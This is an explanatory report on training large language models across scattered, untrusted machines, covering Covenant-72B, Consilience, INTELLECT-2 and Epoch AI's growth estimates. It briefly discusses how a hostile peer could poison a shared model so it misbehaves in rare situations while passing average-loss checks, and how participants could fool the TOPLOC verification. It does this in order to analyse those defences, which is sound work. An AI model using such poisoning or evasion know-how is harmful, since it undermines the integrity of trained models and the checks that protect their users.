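A peer could send a pseudo-gradient large enough to swamp everyone else's. Covenant-72B's training system rescales each contribution relative to the median size before averaging, so with 20 contributors, one peer controls only about a twentieth of the update. Lidin and colleagues report that a similar rescaling considerably reduced the harm from faulty peers in an earlier run, and that it didn't slow learning in a simulation where everyone cooperated.

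In that earlier run, which trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds, each round averaged the work of the 15 highest-rated peers, but the validators could test only 5. Most contributions were therefore accepted because of their owners' past scores. A peer with a good record could turn hostile and do some damage before its rating fell.

The 2025 paper acknowledges this risk and the risk of malicious behavior that the scoring doesn't detect at all. Deliberate poisoning is the obvious worry, because the validator measures average performance on ordinary text and could miss a contribution that improves this average but also teaches the model to misbehave in rare situations. Rescaling offers less protection if one person controls several peers, though each peer would have to do real work to keep its place.

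Gauntlet is therefore better at stopping people who want payment without doing the work than at stopping those willing to do the work in order to sabotage the model. The first group is probably much larger in a project that pays its contributors.

### What the blockchain and the cloud storage do

Covenant-72B was trained on Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers) with its own cryptocurrency, TAO. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) describes a marketplace in which people earn tokens for contributing AI models and evaluating those of others. Bittensor is divided into projects called subnets, each devoted to one task. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO* explains that a subnet's owner sets its rules, miners do the AI work, and validators grade it and put up TAO as security. Covenant AI ran Subnet 3, then called Templar.

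The blockchain handles registration, timing and payment. Peers register on it and publish the addresses and access keys for their storage. Its clock determines whether an upload arrived on time, and validators post the scores that determine each peer's reward.

The pseudo-gradients are far too large for a blockchain, so peers exchange them through Cloudflare R2, a commercial cloud storage service. Each peer uploads its file to its own storage space, and the others download it from there. No peer has to accept an incoming connection, which avoids the home-router problem that Hivemind's developers had to work around. Cloudflare's servers also handle the downloads, so a peer uploads its 2 GB only once. The drawback is that the run depends on Cloudflare.

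#### Who gets paid, and how much

The rewards favor strong peers. Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score from each peer's score and squares the result before dividing up the tokens. If two peers score 1 and 3 points above the lowest, they get 10% and 90% of their combined reward. As the designers intended, someone with ten GPUs earns more by running them as one strong peer than as ten weak ones. Only the best-rated peers' contributions enter the model, so a weak peer adds nothing to it even if it's honest.

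Bittensor issues 3,600 TAO a day, half as many as before December 2025, according to BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*. At the early April 2026 price of $294, that is worth about $1.1 million, spread over some 128 subnets. A subnet gets new tokens only if more money flows into it than out, so the supply of computing power for a training run depends partly on how traders feel about the subnet.

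#### Where control remains central

Peers don't need to be vetted, but they do have to trust the validators. Several validators grade the peers' work to determine their pay, and Bittensor combines the grades. For simplicity, however, in the 2025 system the validator with the most TAO at stake chose which contributions entered the model and supplied the copy that newcomers downloaded. Lidin and colleagues say later versions could decentralize these jobs too.

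Covenant AI also decided how to train the model, extending the schedule when fewer peers took part than planned and shrinking the shared updates when progress slowed late in the run. The blockchain isn't fully open either, since the Opentensor Foundation controls the approval of new entries, according to CVJ.CH. Covenant-72B doesn't count as decentralized training under Kryś and colleagues' strict definition, which rules out any central coordinator.

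### The Covenant-72B run

The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, mostly web text. By the usual rule, that took

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

or eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and 300 times as much as Node-0.

In each round, the peers trained for a fixed 20 minutes, enough for 30 steps, and then exchanged results. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing, compared with about 83% for INTELLECT-1's global setup. The final model took 6,190 rounds of just over 21 minutes each, or about three months.

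But the reported connection speeds don't fit the 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, uploading 2 GB takes nearly two and a half minutes, and downloading the other 19 files takes another ten. The peers would then have spent only about 62% of their time computing. If the limits are really in megabytes per second, which are eight times as large, the transfers take about a minute and a half, much closer to the reported time. The run may therefore have needed much faster connections than reported.

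#### Who took part

An average of 24.4 peers submitted work in each round, and the system used an average of 16.9 submissions, with a limit of 20. It kept some peers in reserve to replace any that dropped out. Some of the unused submissions had failed Gauntlet's checks, but these averages don't show how many went unused because of cheating, poor work or surplus capacity.

At least 70 peer identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an identity can pass from one participant to another. But one person can also register several identities, so there could be fewer than 70 independent participants.

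#### Open to anyone, but not to home computers

Each peer was expected to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 data-center GPUs. Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%* describes the equipment as commodity hardware, which could mislead readers into thinking of gaming computers. The run used ordinary internet connections and required no approval, but a household with a graphics card couldn't usefully take part.

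Training a full copy of the model takes almost 1.2 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, as much as 73 gaming cards with 16 GB each. A gaming card would also be too slow. In each round, a peer processed about 12 million tokens, which takes some 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even if the model fitted on an RTX 3090, the card would need 40 hours at its peak 32-bit speed to do what a B200 server did in 20 minutes, and its upload would arrive far too late to count.

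Sending 2 GB at 60 Mbps would take a manageable four and a half minutes or so. SparseLoCo therefore greatly reduces the problem of slow home uploads, but it does not make the model any smaller.

### How good is the model?

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B against two earlier models trained over the internet, INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience, and two trained in data centers, LLM360's K2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. The compute figures in the table come from the usual rule.

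| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Compute (10²³ FLOP) | 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC, challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
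| ARC, easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

(INTELLECT-1's scores differ from those in its own technical report because the tests used a different setup.)

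Covenant-72B beat both earlier internet-trained models on every test. Its results against the data-center models were mixed. It scored higher than Llama 2 70B on two of the seven tests and lower on the other five, after training with a little over half as much computation.

Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't controlled, since the models differ in their data, training recipes and number of tokens. On MMLU, Covenant-72B scored 62.5, below both data-center models, before a short final phase of training on 14.2 billion tokens of better data, including instructions, code and mathematics. That phase raised its score to 67.1, so its lead on MMLU came from the change of data and can't be credited to SparseLoCo.

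Llama 2 is also an old point of comparison, since Meta released it in 2023. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it's a bit old-fashioned in 2026. The run is good evidence that unvetted peers can train a large model that works, but it doesn't show that they can match current models from large companies.

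Covenant AI then fine-tuned the model for conversation, without using the network of peers. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, the chat version scored 64.7, compared with 45.5 for K2's chat version and 40.7 for Llama 2 70B's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 63.9, between Llama 2's 52.2 and K2's 79.0.

### Nous Research: compressing every step

Nous Research took a different approach when it developed Consilience. It has its own framework for training on scattered GPUs, called DisTrO, and its own network, Psyche. Consilience used an optimizer called DeMo (Decoupled Momentum), which makes each exchange between nodes very small, but the nodes still exchange results after every step.

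An ordinary optimizer with momentum combines the nodes' gradients first and then updates one shared momentum. *DeMo* (2024) instead lets each node keep its own:

new *M* = β × old *M* + (1 − β) × *G*

where *G* is the node's own gradient. Each node sends only the most important part of *M* and subtracts it from its record, so the rest stays for later steps. This is the same error feedback that SparseLoCo later applied to pseudo-gradients.

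To choose what each node sends, DeMo first applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image compression also uses, to rewrite each block of numbers as a sum of wave-like patterns. The node then sends the strongest patterns instead of the largest individual numbers. After combining the nodes' messages, DeMo keeps only the sign of each value, so every parameter moves up or down by the same amount.

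In Sarfi and colleagues' test with the 512-million-parameter model, DeMo's messages were only 10 MB each, but every node had to send 2,445 of them, or about 24 GB. SparseLoCo sent less than 3 GB and reached a lower loss, 2.70 against DeMo's 2.83. SparseLoCo's developers ran this comparison themselves, so an independent replication would make it more convincing. Sarfi and colleagues also found that the cosine transform helped DeMo but slightly harmed SparseLoCo. The first Gauntlet run used DeMo, before Covenant AI switched to its own method.

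#### Psyche and Consilience

Nous announced Psyche in January 2025, according to OAK Research's *Nous Research and Psyche, the open-source, decentralized AI revolution*. Like Covenant AI's system, Psyche coordinates training through a blockchain, in this case Solana. LambdaClass, which helped build Psyche, wrote in its announcement *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* that the network should let anyone contribute idle computing power. But Nous admitted only approved participants to the Consilience run.

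Consilience has 40 billion parameters. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls its training the largest distributed pretraining run up to that time and says it confirmed that training over the internet works at a significant scale. The run processed over a trillion tokens, but the model was weak. It scored below INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests in the table despite using nearly five times as much computation, and its 24.2 on MMLU is no better than guessing among four answers. These results don't prove DeMo was at fault, since the data and many other choices also differed.

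### The two networks since March 2026

Covenant AI left Bittensor on April 9, 2026, a few weeks after publishing its results. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly keeping control of the network. Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, taken away the company's control over its community channels and sold tokens to put pressure on it. The price of Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15% within two hours.

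Steeves, who had co-written the Gauntlet paper, didn't address the accusations in his first public replies. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. If they are accurate, one person could cut off the payments that kept an open training network running. Gauntlet's protections against dishonest peers wouldn't prevent that.

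Dare said that Covenant AI would continue its work on decentralized training elsewhere. Subnet 3 stayed on Bittensor under a new name, Teutonic. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that the subnet had committed to training a 1-trillion-parameter model, starting in the second half of May.

By August it had produced a model a hundred times smaller. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* describes the 10-billion-parameter model, which came out of a 70-day contest. Each miner took the current best model, trained it further alone and submitted the result. If the new version had a reliably lower loss, it became the starting point for everyone else.

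This arrangement needs no exchange of gradients, so slow connections matter much less. *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*, from The TAO Daily, which covers Bittensor enthusiastically, adds that miners may use any hardware and any training method. But the miners take turns improving the model instead of training it together, and most of their work is lost because only 203 of the 2,163 challengers won.

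An earlier contest on another Bittensor subnet had similar drawbacks. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) report that every miner had to fit the whole model on its own machines and that rewarding only the winner encouraged miners to hoard their models. Home users still face the first problem in Teutonic's contest, because its model is as large as INTELLECT-1.

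Nous Research had meanwhile changed its priorities. In its post on Psyche's next phase, it said it would move "from provability to performance" and use the network for many smaller experiments to find better training recipes. It also planned to use Psyche to train a version of its Hermes 4 model, starting from a 36-billion-parameter model by ByteDance. By July 2026, Nous was finalizing a funding round of at least $75 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, according to The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026). The article attributes the growing interest in the company to its Hermes agent.

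## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning on scattered machines

In most of the runs described so far, participants' machines computed changes to a model and then had to exchange them. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect asked participants only to generate text with an existing model and send it in, while a central cluster did the training. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used this arrangement in 2025 to improve a 32-billion-parameter model's mathematics and programming.

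### Learning from the model's own answers

The earlier runs taught models to predict text that people had already written. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards and uses text that the model writes itself:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program scores each answer. In INTELLECT-2, a correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, and code had to pass every test to count as correct.
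3. The optimizer changes the parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The updated model writes the next set of answers.

INTELLECT-2 used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each answer with the others for the same problem. In its simplest form, an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

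The first step suits slow connections because the machines that write answers don't need to communicate with each other. Each one just downloads the current model and uploads the text it writes. This step also takes much of the computation, because a model needs a separate forward pass for each token it writes, whereas training can process a whole answer at once. Kryś and colleagues estimate that there can easily be 1,000 forward passes for every backward pass.

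The uploads in INTELLECT-2 were small. Each round used 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems. If every answer were 10,000 tokens long, all the participants together would upload about 41 million tokens per round, or 160 MB at 4 bytes per token. The model was a 62 GB download.

### Training on answers from an older model

Many reinforcement learning systems alternate between generating answers and training on them, using the same chips for both. Over the internet, the training chips would sit idle while the new model was sent to participants and their answers came back. Prime Intellect's software, PRIME-RL, instead runs generation and training as separate programs that exchange only files. The training is asynchronous because it uses answers from a slightly older version of the model and never waits for answers from the newest one.

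In one of the two main experiments, sending a new version of the model to all the nodes took 14 minutes on average. The trainers had enough checked answers for a round 22 minutes later, about 36 minutes after the sending began. A round of training took about 22 minutes, so the trainers were well into their second round when answers from a given version arrived. Prime Intellect therefore planned for answers that were two rounds old.

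Jaghouar and colleagues tested whether learning from outdated answers harms the model. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewards rose as quickly with delays of up to four rounds as with no delay. A slightly older version of the model can still find correct solutions that are worth learning from. However, the test used answers of at most about 2,000 tokens, and the team didn't repeat it at 32 billion parameters.

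Prime Intellect built a network of relay servers called SHARDCAST to distribute each new version of the model. It cuts the model into pieces so that nodes can start downloading before the relays have received the whole file. Nodes choose relays at random, favoring those that have recently been fast and reliable, because the fastest relay would slow down if every node chose it. Each node then checks that its assembled copy matches the original. The team decided against letting participants pass the model to each other because that would have revealed their internet addresses and exposed them to attack.

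### TOPLOC: checking that a stranger ran the right model

Anyone with suitable hardware could contribute answers to INTELLECT-2. Participants had a reason to cheat by running a smaller model, since it needs less computing power and its answers look much the same. Covenant AI's Gauntlet accepts any contribution that improves the model, but INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) to check whether each participant had run the correct model.

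The method relies on the activations that the model's last layer produces as it writes. A different model would produce very different numbers, so they work as a fingerprint:

1. For every 32 tokens, the participant's machine selects the 128 largest activations and encodes them in a proof of 258 bytes.
2. The participant uploads the answer with its proofs.
3. A trusted validator runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and finds the 128 largest activations.
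4. The validator compares the two sets and rejects the answer if they differ too much.

Checking an answer is up to 100 times faster than generating it, since the validator already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together. Validators also check only a random sample of the uploads, and participants don't know which ones. Participants who fail a check are penalized and removed from the run.

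The comparison has to allow for small differences because graphics cards round numbers differently. Large activations are the least affected, which is why TOPLOC uses them. Ong and colleagues counted how many of the 128 values differed in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size, and set the limit at 38:

| Test | Values that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on A100 and RTX 4090 cards | at most 20 |
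| Same model with different versions of the attention software | at most 28 |
| Same model with an added instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

In these tests, the check accepted every unaltered answer and rejected every altered one. The RTX 4090 results show that it works on at least some consumer hardware.

TOPLOC keeps its proofs small by storing the formula of a curve that passes through all the values, so it doesn't have to store their positions. Suppose a proof has only two values, 10 at position 3 and 18 at position 7. The line *y* = 4 + 2*x* passes through both, so the participant sends 4 and 2. The validator finds the largest activations in its own copy, at positions 3 and 7, and puts those positions into the formula to recover 10 and 18. A curve through 128 values needs 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each, while listing the positions and values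 directly would take 6 bytes per value.

Producing the proofs slowed INTELLECT-2's participants by only about 1%. Cryptographic methods can offer stronger guarantees but are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one of them would need about 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

#### What the check can miss

TOPLOC can't detect which model generated a text. A participant could generate an answer with a small model, then run the finished text through the correct model to get valid activations. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also checked the probability the correct model assigned to each token. If another model generated the text, many of these probabilities are close to zero.

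Other checks dealt with simpler ways to save work. An answer had to reach the maximum length or end at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%, so participants couldn't cut answers short. A formula assigned problems based on each participant's address, so participants couldn't choose easy ones.

Ong and colleagues list slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes as difficult to detect, and they found only a narrow margin between answers generated at 8-bit and 16-bit precision. They didn't test whether TOPLOC detects compression of the model's working memory.

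Participants' machines ran the code that the model wrote and reported the rewards. The technical report describes a check that the rewards fell within an allowed range. Since 0 and 1 are both allowed, that check alone wouldn't catch a participant who marked a wrong answer as correct.

### The INTELLECT-2 run

Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a model that already reasoned at length before answering, and ran its experiments over two weeks. The training data contained 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming tasks.

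Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2 used over 800 nodes and calls it the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run up to the end of 2025. But only the generation of answers was decentralized. The trainers and validators were trusted machines, and a central service assigned the work.

#### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

In an early test with a 7-billion-parameter model, rewards barely improved until the team removed problems that were too easy or too hard, keeping only those the model solved in one to four of eight attempts. During the main run, they also discarded every group of answers with identical scores and requested more until they had a full round.

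This filtering gave the participants more work. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, writing answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training in the two main experiments. That is surprisingly high, because writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6. A ratio of 4.5 would require participants to write more than 13 tokens for every token used in training. Filtering could explain part of this, but the figure may reflect the computing power in use rather than the operations performed. Epoch AI notes that memory speed limits how fast a model can write, so writing takes more GPU time than its operation count suggests.

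#### Keeping the training stable

Larger models were prone to sudden jumps in their error, some of which ended in collapse. The team traced many of these jumps to a gap in GRPO. For each token, the method calculates a ratio, ρ, between the token's current probability and its probability at the start of the round. With *A* as the answer's advantage, the token contributes

the smaller of ρ × *A* and clip(ρ) × *A*

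to the training objective, where clip(ρ) keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. This limits the effect of good answers but not of bad ones. If a token in a bad answer has become 100 times as likely and *A* is −0.25, the contribution is −25, enough to distort the whole update. The team capped the ratio at 4 for bad answers, which reduces the contribution in this example to −1.

The cap helped considerably but didn't solve the problem. In the team's preliminary experiments, the models' word choices became more predictable, then less so, and collapse soon followed. QwQ-32B, which had already been through a round of reinforcement learning, was less stable than a similar model that hadn't, possibly for that reason. These problems have no obvious connection to slow links or volunteers' machines, and they could limit how long such a run lasts.

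#### A thinking budget that the model ignored

Prime Intellect also wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks. Each prompt gave a target length, and the reward fell as the answer moved away from it:

total reward = task score − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

A correct answer that missed its target length by 1,000 tokens would score 0.7 instead of 1. The penalties fell during training, but too slowly for the model to learn to meet its targets. Jaghouar and colleagues say the runs were too short and that they don't know exactly why progress was slower than in their smaller experiments.

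### Did the model improve?

Rewards on the training problems rose significantly. On standard tests, the gains over QwQ-32B were small:

| Test | INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 78.8 | 76.6 | 78.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 66.1 | 64.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 66.8 | 66.3 | 71.6 |
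| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.5 | 83.4 | 82.7 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. The gain of 2.2 points is less than one question and well within the range of chance. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine smaller models 20 times each and found that scores on such short tests typically varied by 5 to 15 points with the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) shows that larger models vary too, with a 32-billion-parameter model averaging 70.0 on AIME 2024 with one seed and 75.0 with another.

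Kryś and colleagues go further and write that INTELLECT-2 "seems to underperform relative to its base model", citing Hochlehnert and colleagues. The main results table in the paper they cite covers only models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the finding may come from the paper's online leaderboard. Without the scores and their margins of error, it's hard to know how much weight to give this claim.

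The scores that QwQ's developers published seem to support it. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists QwQ-32B at 79.5 on AIME 2024 and 69.5 on AIME 2025, both higher than INTELLECT-2's results. But comparing scores across the two reports is unreliable. The Qwen report gives QwQ-32B higher scores than Prime Intellect's report does, yet it gives DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B a lower score on AIME 2025, 49.6 compared with 58.4.

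Even if INTELLECT-2 is worse than QwQ-32B, training on scattered machines may not be the cause. Kryś and colleagues say the cause could equally be a flaw in reinforcement learning methods more generally. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested models that had been given reinforcement learning after they were already trained to reason, and found that it had brought most of them no meaningful improvement. Two of these models came from L1, the project whose length rewards Prime Intellect largely copied, and neither beat its starting model.

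Separating these explanations would require training QwQ-32B in a single data center with the same problems and rewards, then testing that model and INTELLECT-2 many times. Until then, the safest conclusion is that INTELLECT-2 performs about as well as the original QwQ-32B. The run did show that strangers' machines can supply usable answers to a large training run.

### Can home computers take part?

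Jaghouar and colleagues say that participants can use consumer graphics cards, and writing answers takes much less memory than training. Training a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 512 GB, at 16 bytes per parameter, while running it takes about 64 GB, at 2 bytes per parameter. No single gaming card has that much memory. Three 24 GB cards could hold the model, but with little room left for the working memory that long answers need.

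People who run large models at home usually get around this by storing the parameters at lower precision. At 4 bits each, the model would shrink to 16 GB and fit on one 24 GB card. But this changes the activations, and TOPLOC is designed partly to detect such compressed models. Kryś and colleagues note that an Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 GB of memory can run even DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but only at less than 8 bits per parameter, so it could face the same problem in a run with strict checks.

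Bandwidth is the other obstacle. INTELLECT-2's nodes downloaded each new version of the model at an average of about 590 Mbps. At 100 Mbps, the download would take 83 minutes, and the trainers would finish nearly four more rounds in that time. The relays kept only the last five versions, and the system usually rejected answers from outdated versions.

The participants probably weren't typical households. The technical report mentions full H100 servers among the nodes and thanks 18 contributors, most of them by online alias. If these 18 supplied most of the 800 nodes, they averaged more than 20 each, which suggests rented machines or server farms.

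Smaller models suit home computers much better. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB to run at 16-bit precision, which just fits on a 16 GB card, and downloads in about 19 minutes at 100 Mbps. For larger models, several home computers could each hold some of the layers, as in Petals. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect later used this approach in SYNTHETIC-2, a project that generated training data on scattered machines.

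### INTELLECT-3 and later work

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally. The training combined ordinary fine-tuning with asynchronous reinforcement learning on a larger scale than INTELLECT-2's. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that the model scored 90.8 on AIME 2024 and 88.0 on AIME 2025. It also reports higher scores on every test than those of GLM-4.5 Air, which the Chinese company Z.ai trained from the same base model.

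Epoch AI believes INTELLECT-3's success helps make larger decentralized runs possible. It suggests that asynchronous training can produce a strong model, which INTELLECT-2 left in doubt. But INTELLECT-3 did not have to deal with slow downloads or untrusted participants, and its higher scores are partly due to a different starting model.

Other researchers are working on what INTELLECT-3 left out. *HetRL* (2025) addresses reinforcement learning on mixed hardware, and *AuroraRL* (2026) presents a system designed to make reinforcement learning over a decentralized network faster, cheaper and more tolerant of failures.

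## How large could volunteer networks become

In December 2025, Epoch AI compared the growth of decentralized training over the internet with that of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. It concluded that decentralized training at frontier scale is technically feasible, but that its developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

### The catch-up calculation

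The largest decentralized runs of 2025 used about 1,000 times less computation than Grok 4, an xAI model that took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But they were growing faster. Epoch AI found that their scale had increased about 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew 5-fold a year. The gap was therefore closing 4-fold a year:

years to catch up = log(1,000) / log(20/5) ≈ 5

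Epoch AI's figure of five and a half years corresponds to a gap of about 2,000 times in computation. That is reasonable, since Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as much computation as Consilience.

The result depends heavily on the growth rates. Epoch AI puts frontier growth between 4-fold and 6-fold a year, with 90% confidence. The rate for decentralized runs is less certain. Growth of 600,000-fold works out to 20-fold a year if it took four and a half years, but only 14-fold a year if it took five.

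| Decentralized growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 4-fold | 4.3 |
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 5.0 |
| 20-fold | 6-fold | 5.7 |
| 14-fold | 5-fold | 6.7 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 10 |
| 5-fold | 5-fold | never |

Decentralized training also started very small. A run 600,000 times smaller than the largest decentralized run of 2025 takes at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one RTX 3090 could do in eight hours at its peak 32-bit speed. A project can grow from one graphics card to Covenant-72B's 20 or so servers without attracting many participants, but growing 20-fold twice more would take about 8,000 such servers.

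Frontier training runs are also growing. If both trends held for five years, decentralized runs would catch up at about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 3,000 times Grok 4's total. They would have to grow 3.2-million-fold to close a gap that is now 1,000-fold.

### What the connections could support

Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to be the first limit on this growth. To show why, it estimates how much larger INTELLECT-1 could have been with later methods. INTELLECT-1's nodes sent 8 bits per number. Sending only a quarter of the numbers, at 4 bits each, would make each exchange an eighth of the size, so the same connections could handle a model eight times as large. Under the usual guideline, a larger model should also train on proportionally more text, so the run would take 8 × 8 = 64 times as much computation.

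Streaming DiLoCo, which lets nodes compute while they exchange data, could double the model's size again and quadruple the computation. Together, these changes would allow a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Covenant-72B has since confirmed part of this estimate. It has seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 but was trained on only slightly more text.

### How much computing power the networks have

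Epoch AI puts the effective speed of the largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. It estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could deliver about 3 × 10²⁰, or 300 times as much, when training at 8-bit precision and 30% of its theoretical speed.

The details that Lidin and colleagues published about Covenant-72B suggest a much lower speed for the network. Each peer processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, the system used the work of 16.9 peers on average, and a round took about 1,270 seconds. This gives

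6 × 72.7 billion × 11.8 million × 16.9 / 1,270 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

or about a thirteenth of Epoch AI's figure. The higher number may describe what the participants' chips could do in theory instead of the work that went into the model. By the lower number, the Atlanta site is more than 4,000 times as fast.

Networks of smaller cards are further behind. The Pluralis-8B training run averaged about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over 40 days. Its machines, including Pluralis's own, had a combined rated speed of 39,749 trillion operations per second, according to Avraham and colleagues. About 40 H100s have the same rated speed.

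### Spare chips in data centers

These networks might be able to use chips that already exist. Epoch AI estimates that the world has AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, with the largest data centers each holding less than 2% of the total. A separate Epoch AI estimate suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

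However, chips that these companies don't use may already be in use elsewhere. Their owners can rent them out or run their own services on them, so a decentralized project would have to offer a better deal. Epoch AI considers it infeasible to gather most of this stock, and looks instead at two networks that attracted large numbers of machines.

### Folding@home

Folding@home, the volunteer project that simulates proteins, grew enormously early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in April 2020, more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined, as reported in TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined* (2020). Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that speed would give

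2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which Epoch AI compares to the training of GPT-4 and Llama 3. It's about 40 times as much as Covenant-72B used.

But the record speed overstates what the project could do at any moment. Folding@home publishes two speeds, and the higher one counts some GPU operations as several, because an ordinary processor would need several to do the same work. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) gives the peak as 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at full precision, about half the usual figure. The project's totals also include every device that has returned work in the past 50 days, and AnandTech (2020) points out that these devices aren't all online at once.

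The peak was also temporary. Before the pandemic, Folding@home had about 30,000 volunteers and ran at roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second, according to Guru3D's *Folding@home Passes 1.5 ExaFLOPS in compute performance*. A hundred days at that speed would provide less than twice the computation used to train Covenant-72B, even if all of it were useful for training.

Kryś and colleagues warn against applying Folding@home's speed directly to AI because protein simulation is a very different kind of work. Folding@home's volunteers could work alone and send back small files. TechSpot reported that about 6 terabytes of results arrived per hour at the peak. Gensyn's *GPT@home* reports 2 million volunteer devices, so each returned about 3 MB per hour on average. By contrast, the volunteers who trained sahajBERT, a tiny language model, averaged about 7 GB of traffic per hour.

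Kryś and colleagues calculated that about 280,000 GPUs supplied 94% of Folding@home's speed, while 4.8 million CPUs supplied the rest. Computers without a good graphics card would therefore add little to a training run. Newer gaming cards, however, have circuits for low-precision matrix multiplication, which speed up AI training far more than protein simulation. A modern network with the same number of cards could be much faster than Folding@home was.

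### Bitcoin and Ethereum

Bitcoin miners compete for payment by making huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle. Epoch AI estimates that their equipment is worth about $30 billion, based on the network's speed of about 943 billion billion guesses per second and one mining company's cost of $30 million for each billion billion guesses per second. The same money would pay for a data center of about 1 gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times as much as Grok 4 used.

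Bitcoin's mining equipment can't train AI models. Mining involves no floating-point operations, as Long acknowledges, and the specialized chips can only mine. The comparison is therefore about how much people will invest in a shared network, and they invested in Bitcoin because mining pays. A training network would need a comparable source of income. Bittensor was issuing tokens worth about $390 million a year at the token's early April 2026 price.

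Ethereum is a closer comparison because its miners used graphics cards. Gensyn reports that the network ran on several million GPUs at its peak, before Ethereum abandoned mining in 2022. This is good evidence that payments can attract enough GPUs for a very large training run. However, Ethereum's miners didn't have to exchange gradients or hold parts of a large model, so it shows little about how well their GPUs would have worked together to train one.

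### How long the growth could last

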